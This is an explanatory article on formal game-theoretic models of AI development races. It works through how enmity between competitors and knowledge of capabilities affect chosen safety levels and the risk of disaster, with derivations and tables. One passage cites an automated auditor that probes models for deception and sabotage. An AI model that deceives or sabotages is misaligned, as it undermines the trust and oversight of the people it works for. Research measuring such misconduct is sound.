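# Enmity and information in formal models of AI development races

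## What a race model contains

An AI race model is a small game-theoretic model of competitors who each want to be first to build a very powerful AI and can each go faster by taking fewer precautions. The competitors may be research teams, companies or states. Whoever finishes first runs the AI, and everyone suffers if it fails. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the version that later researchers most often start from. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have since added, removed and replaced parts of it.

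At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would back a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said he thought he would. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, and added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange because it leaves unexplained what stops everyone from going slowly if they would all rather do so.

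The main questions about such races are how much safety a competitor gives up as it comes to mind a rival's victory more, and whether knowing more about the others' capabilities or actions makes disaster more or less likely. Openness does not reliably make disaster less likely, although most people would guess that it does and that hostility makes it more likely.

### The common skeleton

The 2013 model has n teams. Each has a capability c, which is its ability to build the AI before it gives up any speed for safety, and each picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Safety reduces a team's speed at a fixed rate, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The safety level therefore measures both how much a team holds itself back and how safe its AI will be if it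 wins.

Suppose one team has capability 0.9 and chooses safety 0.8, while the other has capability 0.7 and chooses 0.5. The scores are 0.1 and 0.2. The weaker team wins, and everyone then faces an even chance of disaster. The stronger team's caution counts for nothing, since only the winner ever switches anything on. (A team whose careless AI blows up early has, by the model's definition, won.)

Each team draws its capability uniformly at random between 0 and µ. The width µ represents the importance of capability relative to corner-cutting, because dropping every precaution gains a team only one point. If µ is 0.5, that point is enough to overturn any difference in capability. If µ is 10, two teams start more than one point apart in 81% of draws, and the less capable team, the laggard, cannot catch the leader even by dropping every precaution. The capability gap between leader and laggard,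 written Δ, recurs in the later models.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes safety as a tax on capability, because checks and staged deployment slow development. The tradeoff between safety and speed predates AI. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that Edward Teller, while working on the Manhattan Project, feared that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere. He privately urged the US government to delay so that physicists could run more calculations and tests. The team showed that the danger was improbable, but Teller and his colleagues kept worrying until after the first test.

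Other models keep the trade-off between safety and speed but change what competitors choose or how often they choose it. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), competitors play many rounds and choose in each one between a safe move, which is slower and costs more, and an unsafe one. Roussel and colleagues let a state either pause, with s = 1, or race, with s = 0.85. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose a speed at every moment, from pausing to racing at full speed, but don't choose a safety level. A safety threshold (the state of alignment research, for example) rises at its own steady rate, and the firms' choices depend on how far their capabilities exceed it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm chooses only when to stop.

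The basic model omits customers who punish careless developers, reputations that developers want to protect, and regulators. All of these would reward caution, so a result about how dangerous a race is depends partly on their absence. This is a reason to trust the direction of an effect more than any particular probability of disaster.

### Expected utility and equilibrium

To predict what competitors will do, modellers need to specify what the competitors want and how they respond to one another. Nearly all modellers use expected utility to represent what competitors want. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an option's expected utility is the sum of the numerical values the decision-maker places on its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. A rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility.

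On the second point they use equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. In a small example, much cruder than the real models, two equally capable teams each choose to be careful (s = 1) or hasty (s = 0.8). If they choose alike, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is hasty, it wins for certain. A team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e, the enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. The table gives a team's expected utility for e = 0.6 and e = 0.2.

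| The team's situation | e = 0.6 | e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, rival careful | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Hasty, rival careful | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Careful, rival hasty | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Hasty, rival hasty | 0.56 | 0.72 |

The first entry, for instance, is half of 1 plus half of 0.4. In the column for e = 0.6, a team facing a careful rival gets 0.80 from haste and 0.70 from care. Against a hasty rival, it gets 0.56 from haste and 0.32 from care. Haste is better either way, so both teams choose it without being confused or reckless. They run a 20% risk of disaster, and each gets 0.56 when both could have had 0.70.

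At e = 0.2, by contrast, a team facing a careful rival does better to stay careful (0.90 against 0.80), so mutual care is an equilibrium. Mutual haste is also an equilibrium, because a team gains nothing by being the only careful one. The model does not determine which of the two occurs. Roussel and colleagues make the same point with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Meeting at either shop is a stable outcome, and the theory does not predict which one they will end up in. In the race example, the careful equilibrium disappears once e rises above 0.4.

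Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real competitors could reach an equilibrium through gradual cuts to safety. One team reduces its safety a little, the others respond by reducing theirs, and this continues until no team gains from another cut. The 2013 model does not simulate this process but solves for the equilibrium directly. When a team knows its own capability but not its rival's, the equilibrium is a rule that assigns a safety level to every capability a team might have, rather than a single safety level for each team.

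### Enmity as a ratio

The number e did a lot of work in that table, so it needs an exact meaning. A competitor cares about three outcomes: it wins safely, a rival wins safely, or there is a disaster. Enmity is

e = (value of own safe win − value of rival's safe win) ÷ (value of own safe win − value of disaster).

The numerator is what the competitor loses when a rival succeeds in its place, and the denominator is what it loses in an AI disaster. At e = 0 the competitor does not care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is exactly as bad as a disaster. Above 1 it would prefer the disaster, a case that Armstrong and colleagues mention but set aside. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the 2013 model to companies, similarly describes enmity as a firm's comparison between a disaster and another firm's win.

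The word "enmity" can mislead because e is a ratio, which rises if a state hates its rival more or fears disaster less. If a state values its own safe win at 100, its rival's at 40 and a disaster at −100, its enmity is 60 ÷ 200, or 0.3. If it comes to hate the rival more and values the rival's win at −20, its enmity rises to 120 ÷ 200, or 0.6. Enmity also rises to 0.6 (60 ÷ 100) if the state still values the rival's win at 40 but fears disaster less and values it at 0.

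These two states feel quite differently about the world, but they are equivalent in any race model of this kind. Multiplying the hater's numbers (100, −20, −100) by one half and adding 50 gives 100, 40 and 0, which are the other state's numbers. The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares utilities with temperature, which Celsius and Fahrenheit measure using different zeros and different sizes of degree. Multiplying every payoff by a positive number and adding a constant changes neither e nor any choice.

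Enmity, e, is the highest risk of disaster that a competitor would accept in order to win, when the alternative is a rival's certain and safe victory. A competitor with e = 0.6 would accept a 60% risk. This interpretation uses lotteries to measure preferences, a method described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*. For example, someone might like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If they are indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up their scale. In a race, winning corresponds to Cardiff, a rival's safe victory to Bangkok, and disaster to Amsterdam.

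That reading helps show which values are extreme. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they found lagging behind a rival unacceptable. Accepting a 10% risk requires an e of only 0.1 if victory is certain once disaster is avoided, and about 0.18 if each side would then have an even chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues make their main comparison of risks at e = 0.9, where a state would accept a 90% risk of disaster rather than let its rival win safely. Results at such values describe a very bitter race, or one in which losing is almost as bad as disaster.

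Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish two sources of enmity. One is dislike of the rival. The US government set aside some of J. Robert Oppenheimer's concerns about the atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would win, and it would presumably have taken smaller risks if the rival had been Britain. The other source is the harm of falling behind, whoever the rival is. States competing over the next fighter jet or tank have little reason to cut corners, even against a bitter enemy, because coming second leaves them only slightly worse off than coming first. They have more reason to cut corners when the technology would give the winner a large jump in power.

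The equilibrium depends only on e, not on whether e comes from dislike of the rival or from the harm of losing. The source matters a lot to anyone who wants to lower e, because trust between governments reduces the dislike, while an arrangement to share the winner's gains reduces the harm of losing. Some modellers therefore split e into parts. Roussel and colleagues use a winner's advantage W, from 0 to 1, which combines hostility, benefits that spill over to the loser, and how fast victory turns into military strength. A separate parameter, C, measures how bad a catastrophe would be. If a catastrophe counts as −C, enmity as defined here is W ÷ (1 + C), so a state with W = 1 and C = 1 has an e of 0.5.

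The utilities of two different agents have no common unit, as the encyclopedia's entry on decision theory explains. When both competitors in a model have an e of 0.6, they are willing to make the same trades, but they would not necessarily suffer equally from a disaster or hate each other equally.

### What a competitor can know

"More information" sounds like a single thing, and in these models it can be any of four.

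A competitor may or may not know its own capability, and may or may not know its rival's. Most of the static models compare three cases: no information, when competitors know nobody's capability; private information, when each knows only its own; and public information, when everyone knows everyone's. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that ignorance of one's own capability was close to the real position of AI researchers, who had a fair idea of their resources and knowledge but did not know how hard AI was or which route led there. States have both hidden and revealed their capabilities. The Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme in closed cities that most maps did not show, while the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953 served partly to show each side what the other could do.

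In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add a parameter called decisiveness, written m, for how reliably the better performer comes first; when m is low, a weaker competitor can win by luck. Luck is distinct from ignorance of capability. A state could know both capabilities exactly and still be unsure who will win, because research depends partly on chance. In the no-information case, by contrast, a state does not even know whether its resources contribute to progress.

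The last kind of knowledge is whether a rival has stopped or is still racing. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the 2013 model cannot address this, because its teams choose once and there is nothing to watch. They use "transparency" to mean how quickly a competitor learns that its rival has stopped or slowed down, which matters once a race unfolds over time. Two laboratories that know each other's capabilities exactly might still have no way to check whether a promised pause is being kept, and a treaty inspector might be able to confirm the pause while knowing little about either laboratory's capabilities.

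*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) collects exceptions to the usual expectation that more knowledge helps or, at worst, does nothing. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Sometimes the harm falls on the person who learns the information. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who wears a blindfold cannot judge the distance and so cannot reliably swerve at the last moment, which gives an opponent who sees the blindfold a strong reason to swerve first. The driver loses this advantage by taking the blindfold off.

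Armstrong and colleagues report a hazard of this kind in their model, where the risk of disaster is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. The harm is wider than in chicken because it falls on every team. Bostrom restricts such hazards to true information, which excludes the case of a government that cuts corners because of a false report about its rival's progress. Better information would have helped that government. Albert Einstein saw his part in the atomic bomb in roughly this way, saying afterwards that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

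## The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model: how enmity lowers safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published their model twice, as an eight-page technical report in October 2013 and as an article in the journal *AI and Society* in 2016. They added a closing sentence to the article's abstract, saying that if the results persist in more realistic models, they point towards safer ways of developing AI. Later modellers have mostly tested whether the results persist, and Roussel and colleagues still called the model foundational in May 2026.

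Each of the n teams draws its capability c independently between 0 and µ, and the team with the highest capability minus safety, c − s, wins. All teams have the same enmity e, between 0 and 1, towards every rival. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. A winner with safety s avoids disaster with probability s, so its expected payoff is s and each losing team's is (1 − e)s.

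Every team, including the winner, therefore wants the winner to be careful. *Superintelligence 28*, a March 2015 discussion guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, points out that if precautions had only drawbacks, nobody would take any, with or without competition. In the 2013 model, a team takes precautions because they make a win worth more, even though they lower its chance of winning.

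Armstrong and colleagues mention several refinements that they left out, such as enmities that differ from team to team, imprecise knowledge of capabilities, and a race that unfolds over time. They thought the simple version was informative enough, and a reader can follow its whole solution with a little algebra.

### What a small cut in safety gains and costs

Suppose each team has settled on a safety level, and one team considers cutting its own by a tiny amount, ε. Its score rises by ε, so it now wins some races that it would have lost. In each of those races it swaps a rival's victory, worth (1 − e)s, for its own, worth about s. The difference is es. But in the races that it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to fail, by ε. So:

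gain = (extra chance of winning) × es

cost = (chance of winning anyway) × ε

A team cuts safety if the gain from doing so exceeds the loss. In equilibrium the gain and loss are equal, unless the teams are already at full safety and the loss from a cut would be at least as large as the gain. Enmity affects only the gain. The more a team minds a rival winning, the more it gains from each race it takes from a rival by cutting safety, while the loss from the cut stays the same.

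The gain also depends on s. It shrinks as safety falls, because winning with a dangerous AI isn't worth much, so the teams stop cutting safety before it reaches zero.

**No information.** When nobody knows any capability, all the teams are in the same position. They choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A cut of ε changes the result only if the strongest rival is ahead by less than ε. Capabilities are spread evenly over a range of width µ, so the chance of this is ε/µ, however many rivals there are. The gain is es × ε/µ and the cost is ε/n. Setting them equal gives

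s = µ/(en),

or full safety if µ is at least en. Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 0.8. If both have a safety of 0.9, a cut of 0.01 gains a team about 0.0072 and costs it 0.005, so it cuts. At a safety of 0.625 the gain has fallen to 0.005 as well, and there both teams stay.

**Private information.** A team that knows only its own capability, x, needs a rule s(x) that sets its safety level for each capability it might have. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the score x − s(x) rises with x, since otherwise a team would do better by discarding some of its capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues later proved this for two states. The most capable team then always wins, so a team with capability x wins with probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that all n − 1 rivals are less capable.

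The extra chance of winning takes one more step, because a cut moves a team up the scale of scores and the model spreads rivals evenly over the scale of capabilities. Let s′(x) be the rate at which safety rises with capability. Scores then rise with capability at the rate 1 − s′(x). If safety rises by 0.6 for each extra point of capability, for instance, scores rise by only 0.4, and a cut of 0.01 takes a team past rivals who are up to 0.025 more capable. In general a cut of ε passes rivals up to ε/(1 − s′(x)) ahead, and the chance that the strongest rival is among them is that width times (n − 1)xⁿ⁻²/µⁿ⁻¹. Setting gain equal to cost and cancelling leaves

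es(n − 1) = x(1 − s′(x)).

A straight line solves this equation:

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

with full safety for any team whose x is at least en − e + 1. With two teams and e = 0.5, a team with capability 0.9 chooses a safety of 0.6, and a team with capability 0.3 chooses 0.2. The weaker team is more reckless because it pays for recklessness only in races that it would have won anyway, and it has few of those.

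**Public information.** When everyone knows every capability, there is nothing to average over, and what matters is whether the second-ranked team wants to overtake the leader. Say the leader has safety s and the laggard is Δ less capable. To overtake, the laggard has to go just below s − Δ, and that is then what its victory is worth. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays whenever s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which is the same as es being greater than Δ. The leader therefore takes as many precautions as it can without giving the laggard a reason to overtake:

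s = Δ/e,

or full safety if the gap is at least as large as e. With capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. The laggard could win by dropping just below 0.2, but it already gets half of 0.4 by losing.

Emery-Xu and colleagues worked out the laggard's safety level when luck plays no part. It is (1 − e)Δ/e, or 0.2 in this example, which makes both scores exactly 0.5. The leader wins, but would lose if it took any further precaution. The laggard's low safety does no direct damage, since nobody ever runs its AI, but it keeps the leader from raising its own safety above 0.4.

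### How much enmity adds to the risk

All three formulas have e in the denominator, so more enmity means less safety, except where the teams stay at full safety regardless. The probability of disaster is one minus the winner's safety, averaged over the capabilities the teams might draw. For two teams and µ = 1, the 2013 formulas give a disaster probability of 1 − 1/(2e) with no information (or zero if e is 0.5 or less), 1 − 2/(3 + 3e) with private information, and e − e²/3 with public information. The table lists the resulting risks.

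| Enmity e | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 34% | 1% |

Risk never falls as enmity rises, but the benefit of reducing enmity varies a great deal. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 removes the danger completely when teams know nothing, and takes only 11 percentage points off when each knows its own capability. (Ignorance is the safest condition throughout, while the order of the other two depends on e and µ.)

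Lower safety hurts the teams too. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* derives a firm's expected payoff before it knows its capability, when each firm is equally likely to win. With two firms, µ = 1, e = 0.5 and public information, that payoff is 0.44. It would be 0.75 if both firms were as safe as possible.

### The importance of capability and the number of teams

A larger µ makes every version of the race safer. With two teams and e = 1, the risk is at least 95% in all three information conditions when µ is 0.1. When µ is 4, the risk is zero with no information, 8% with private information and 23% with public information. As µ approaches zero, capability hardly affects who wins, and the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

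The windfall-clause paper describes µ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. On that reading, µ depends mostly on the technology, and Armstrong and colleagues doubted that anyone could do much to change it. Their best suggestion was to steer research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. This assumes that people can identify such approaches early enough to choose them.

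Adding teams usually raises the risk. At e = 0.5 and µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 0% to 60% with no information, from 56% to 72% with private information, and from 42% to 67% with public information. With no information, the chance that a small safety cut of size ε will win the race is ε/µ for any number of teams, but each team in a larger race is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting safety. With public information, adding teams brings the best two closer together. The average gap between them is µ/(n + 1), which falls from a third of the capability range with two teams to a sixth with five.

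With private information, adding teams can lower the risk. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. This is because only teams of low capability take risks in this condition, the most capable team always wins, and the best of five teams is less likely to have low capability than the best of two. Under the model's formula, a third team slightly reduces the risk even at low µ when enmity is below 1/7 (from 69.7% to 68.8% at e = 0.1 and µ = 0.5), although Armstrong and colleagues say that more teams certainly make things worse when µ is low.

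### Almost no enmity

In the table, the danger disappears as enmity does when teams have no information or public information, but it doesn't seem to when they have private information. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss this limit. The results below come from putting very small values of e into their equations, again for two teams and µ = 1.

With public information, the risk is e − e²/3, which does go to zero as e goes to zero. The leader cuts its safety only if its lead is smaller than e. At e = 0.01, only about 2% of pairs are that close, and the leader's average safety in those races is about one half, so the total risk is about 1%.

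With private information the risk is 1 − 2/(3 + 3e), and this falls only to 1/3.

At e = 0.01 the equilibrium rule is s(x) = x/1.01. Each team uses nearly all its capability for safety, so although capabilities range from 0 to 1, scores range only from 0 to about 0.01. A team can therefore pass nearly all the others by reducing its safety by 0.01, and it falls behind nearly all of them if it adds that much.

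Consider a team with capability 0.5. Its equilibrium safety is about 0.495, and its expected utility is about 0.615. If it added 0.005 to its safety, it would lose every race, including those it would otherwise have won against less capable rivals, whose average safety is only about 0.25. Its expected utility would drop to 0.49. If it cut its safety by 0.005, it would win every race, including those it would otherwise have lost to more capable rivals, whose average safety is about 0.74. Its expected utility would again be 0.49. The team has almost no enmity toward its rival and wants little except to avoid a disaster, but it still does best by building an AI with a roughly even chance of causing one, because adding safety would let less safe rivals win.

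Both teams would prefer full safety on both sides, but that doesn't last. A team with a capability of zero, the lowest possible, never wins if both teams are fully safe, and its expected payoff from its rival's victory is 0.99. Cutting safety by 0.005 gives it a small chance of winning with an AI that is 99.5% safe. Winning would then have an expected payoff of 0.995, which is more than 0.99, so it makes the cut. Any team with a capability below 0.01 has a similar reason to cut. Teams slightly above that level then face rivals who are a little less careful and a little faster, so they have a reason to cut too.

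This chain does not start when enmity is exactly zero. If all the other teams are fully safe, a team that is also fully safe is certain to get 1, the most it can get, so full safety is an equilibrium. If the teams settle on that equilibrium, the private-information risk is zero, but with the slightest enmity it jumps to a third.

That jump is weak evidence about real laboratories because it depends on the rule that the higher score always wins, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call a strong assumption. If luck also affects the outcome, even the least capable team has some chance of winning while fully safe, and it loses something with every cut to safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula for the chance of winning implies that full safety is an equilibrium whenever enmity, e, is below 1/m, where m is decisiveness. A moderate amount of luck therefore makes full safety an equilibrium at low enmity,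 but if the slightest lead decides the race, enmity must be very low.

### Trust, joint projects and mergers

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust between nations and groups, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging into joint projects, and agreeing on common aims. Lowering e in these ways would move the equilibrium towards more safety. Teams that coordinate well enough could also agree to leave the equilibrium and take more precautions than each would choose alone. This would be most valuable where µ is low and the race is most dangerous.

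Sharing discoveries can reduce both enmity and the gap between teams. With public information, the leader's safety is Δ/e, the gap divided by enmity, so sharing makes the leader safer only if it reduces enmity proportionally more than the gap. If enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25 while the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, the leader's safety stays at 0.4.

A merger between the top teams can widen the gap between the leader and its nearest rival. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. If the best two merge and the new team is only as capable as the better of them, the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.4. With enmity unchanged at e = 0.5, the leader's safety then rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Armstrong and colleagues considered encouraging groups to merge the most helpful way to change the number of teams. Splitting teams up would help only in special cases with private information, and someone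 would have to ensure that the new teams didn't remember one another's capabilities.

According to the reading-group guide to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues for starting collaboration early, while nobody knows who will gain most from it. But few people take the project seriously at that stage. He proposes that everyone commit to developing superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. If teams believed this commitment, they would mind a rival's victory less. One participant in the reading group replied that everybody would support the principle beforehand, but that anyone with an advantage would be unlikely to share it.

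### Whether safety really slows a team down

Each derivation assumes that a team gains one unit of speed for each unit of safety it gives up. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, questioned this in a comment that appears in *Superintelligence 28*. He thought that firms might invest heavily in safety out of self-interest, for example because customers reward ethical companies. He added that safety and capability might even reinforce each other if the field moved towards AI that works closely with people over long periods. He thought the model was mainly useful for probing assumptions and prompting richer models. Another participant replied that even if some incentives favour safety, the work is needed in the cases where incentives work against it.

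*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Brundage wrote with Amanda Askell and Gillian Hadfield, traces such incentives to the market, liability law, regulation, and a wish not to do harm. It also describes how, if AI advances by a sudden leap, development becomes more like a game that the competitors play only once, as they do in the 2013 model. They then have less reason to cooperate, which weakens one of the supports for caution.

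Some newer evidence supports Brundage. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that work on making models behave as intended has made nearly all leading models more capable, and cites GPT-4, which was far more useful than the raw version of the same model. (An "alignment tax" is the performance a developer loses by making a system safe.) Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, cites results from Petri, an automated auditor that uses realistic conversations to try to draw out deception, sabotage and other misconduct from a model. Misconduct scores fell sharply during 2025 while capabilities rose, and he credits competition with creating strong incentives to build better alignment tools. He makes an exception for xAI and doesn't promise that the trend will continue. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, is more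 reserved. It finds that studies of the alignment tax have measured several different things, and it recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other.

The model can accommodate much of this objection. If full safety lowered a team's score by half a point instead of a whole one, doubling every score would give the original model with µ twice as large. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, the risk would fall from 50% to zero with no information, from 67% to 33% with private information, and from 67% to 42% with public information. A smaller penalty for safety thus makes the race less dangerous, but enmity still lowers safety wherever safety is less than full. This conclusion fails only if extra safety leaves a team's speed unchanged or increases it, in which case every team would choose full safety regardless of enmity.

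Whether safety trades off against speed depends on the last precaution a developer considers, and the average effect of alignment work is a poor guide to that precaution's effect. A company will train its model to follow instructions whether or not it has rivals, because customers want that. The trade-off begins with the precautions that don't pay for themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a company that delays a release for more testing and risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the report found little evidence on how well these work in the long run.

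## The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model: why knowing more can raise risk

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk of disaster is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This holds for any number of teams and any enmity (e) above 0 and up to 1. Whether private or public information has the next lowest risk depends on e and µ. In the abstracts of both versions of their paper, they made the broader claim that the danger grows the more teams know about one another's capabilities and about their own.

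If teams start out knowing nothing, learning their own capabilities always raises the risk. Also learning their rivals' capabilities may raise it further or lower it, though never back to its original level. Armstrong and colleagues state this when they compare the three conditions, but they leave the qualification out of the abstract and the conclusion.

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) cites the model as showing that more transparency about capabilities would, on average, make the race worse, even if it gave nobody any technical help. That is right for teams that start with no information. But if two teams already know their own capabilities, telling each of them the other's capability lowers the risk from 56% to 42% when µ = 1 and e = 0.5.

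### Where private and public information change places

The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams, calculated from the 2013 formulas.

| µ | Enmity e | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0% | 13% | 12% |
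| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0% | 3% | 6% |

When µ is 1, public information is never the worse of the two. When µ is 4, it is worse at all three levels of enmity. In between, the two risks cross. Once µ is at least 1 + e, the private-information risk for two teams is (1 + e)²/(3µ²) and the public-information risk is e/µ − e²/(3µ²). They are equal when

µ = ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e).

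At e = 0.5 this gives µ = 5/3, where both risks are 27%. The crossing moves up as enmity falls, to about 2.2 at e = 0.25 and 4.1 at e = 0.1, so the less the teams mind losing, the wider the range in which openness is safer than secrecy. (The formula holds for e up to about 0.62. Above that, the crossing lies between 1 and 1.62.)

Emery-Xu and colleagues print the same condition with 1 + e cubed when it should be squared. At e = 0.5, the cube would put the crossing at about µ = 2.4, but the table shows that public information is already riskier at µ = 2.

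At maximal enmity (e = 1), private and public information carry the same risk when µ is at most 1, and private information is safer only when µ is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues describe private information as safer at maximal enmity without stating this condition.

### Why ignorance is safest

A team with no information can't tell when cutting safety would be worth the risk, so it can't cut safety only then. It always has a fair chance of winning without cutting safety, and cutting it would make a win more likely to end in disaster. A small cut helps only in the rare race where a rival is just ahead.

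*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 post on the forum LessWrong, traces the danger to a sudden jump in the payoffs. If the higher score always wins, a team that is about to lose narrowly can turn a certain loss into a certain win by giving up almost no safety. The post derives a general rule for two competitors, which is that a team should move resources from safety to speed only if the proportional fall in its chance of building a safe AI is smaller than the proportional rise in its chance of winning times the share of value it would lose if the rival won.

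Suppose two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 each choose a safety of 0.5, and neither knows any team's capability. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, the chance that its AI would be safe falls from 50% to 49%, and its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51%. Both are relative changes of 2%, so the team gains nothing. If both teams learn that their capabilities are identical, the same small cut makes winning certain, and each team undercuts the other until neither takes any precautions. When capabilities are unknown, a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning only slightly, as it would if luck affected the race.

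With private information, even the strongest possible team is no safer than it would have been with no information, so the caution of strong teams doesn't offset the recklessness of weak ones. A team with the highest capability, µ, chooses a safety level of µ/(en − e + 1), whereas a team with no information chooses µ/(en). As long as e is at most 1, the first value is no larger than the second, and every weaker team chooses a lower safety level than the strongest team.

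Strong teams hold back on safety because weak teams choose so little of it. At e = 1 and µ = 1, teams that know their own capability set their safety level at half of it, so their scores spread over a range of width 0.5, compared with 1 for teams that don't know theirs. A small cut in safety therefore moves a team past twice as many rivals, which gives strong teams as well as weak ones more reason to make it.

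The comparison is similar for public information. The average gap between the top two teams is µ/(n + 1), so the leader's average safety is at most µ/(e(n + 1)). This is always below µ/(en), the level ignorant teams would choose if safety had no ceiling. If µ is large enough for ignorant teams to reach full safety, leaders with public information still fall short of it whenever a rival is close.

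### Weak winners and close seconds

With private information, the winner takes risks only if its own capability is low. Since the most capable team always wins, this happens only when every team is weak. With public information, even a very capable winner may take risks, because its decision depends only on how close the second team is.

When µ is large, two teams are much more likely to be close in capability than all the teams are to be weak. Suppose there are two teams, µ is 10 and e is 1. With private information, the winner's AI can fail only if both capabilities are below 2, which happens in 4% of races. It then fails a third of the time on average, for a total risk of 1.3%. With public information, it can fail only if the capabilities differ by less than 1, which happens in 19% of races. It then fails about half the time, for a total risk of 9.7%.

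If µ doubles to 20, the private-information risk falls to a quarter of its previous level, while the public-information risk only halves. Armstrong and colleagues say that, as µ grows, the risk shrinks like 1/µⁿ with private information and like 1/µ with public information, where n is the number of teams, so the difference is larger with more teams. With five teams at µ = 10 and e = 1, the risk is 0.5% with private information and 22% with public information.

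When µ and e are both low, public information is safer than private information. With public information, teams take risks only when the gap between them is smaller than e, so the danger zone shrinks to nothing as enmity disappears. With private information and two teams, a team takes risks when its capability is below 1 + e. This limit never drops below 1, so at µ = 1 every team takes some risk. With public information at the same µ and e = 0.25, the gap is wide enough for full safety in 56% of races.

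### The many equilibria under public information

When e is below 1, the model's rules allow many equilibria. Armstrong and colleagues report the safest one without discussing this choice, and their public-information figures depend on it.

In the earlier example, the teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and an enmity of 0.5. In the reported equilibrium, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the laggard's is 0.2. If the laggard instead takes no precautions, the leader can choose a safety of 0.2 and still match the laggard's score, which is enough to win if the leader wins ties. The leader stays at 0.2 because if it took any more precautions, the laggard would win with an AI that is certain to fail.

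The laggard gets 0.1 by losing, which is half of the leader's 0.2. It has no precautions left to drop, so it can't overtake. Adding precautions wouldn't change its payoff, because it would still lose and nobody would run its AI. Neither team gains by changing its choice alone, so this is also an equilibrium, with an 80% risk of disaster compared with 60% in the reported one. A leader at 0.3 and a laggard at 0.1 would also be in equilibrium.

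In general, the leader's safety can lie anywhere from Δ to Δ/e, but no higher than 1, and the laggard's is exactly Δ lower. If the leader's safety were below Δ, it could add precautions and still beat a laggard that had none. If it were above Δ/e, the laggard would do better to overtake. When e is 1, the two limits are equal and there is only one equilibrium.

This range is wide enough to change the ranking. At µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the public-information risk is 42% if the teams always settle on the safest equilibrium and 67% if they always settle on the most dangerous one. The private-information risk is 56%. If teams did always settle on the most dangerous equilibrium, public information would be worse than private information at every enmity below 1, and the sentence in the abstract would then be correct.

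There are decent reasons to expect the safe end, though. Both teams prefer it, since the loser also benefits from a safer winner. The gradual safety cuts that Armstrong and colleagues describe lead there too. If both teams start at full safety and take turns undercutting each other, the laggard has no reason to continue once the leader's safety has fallen to Δ/e.

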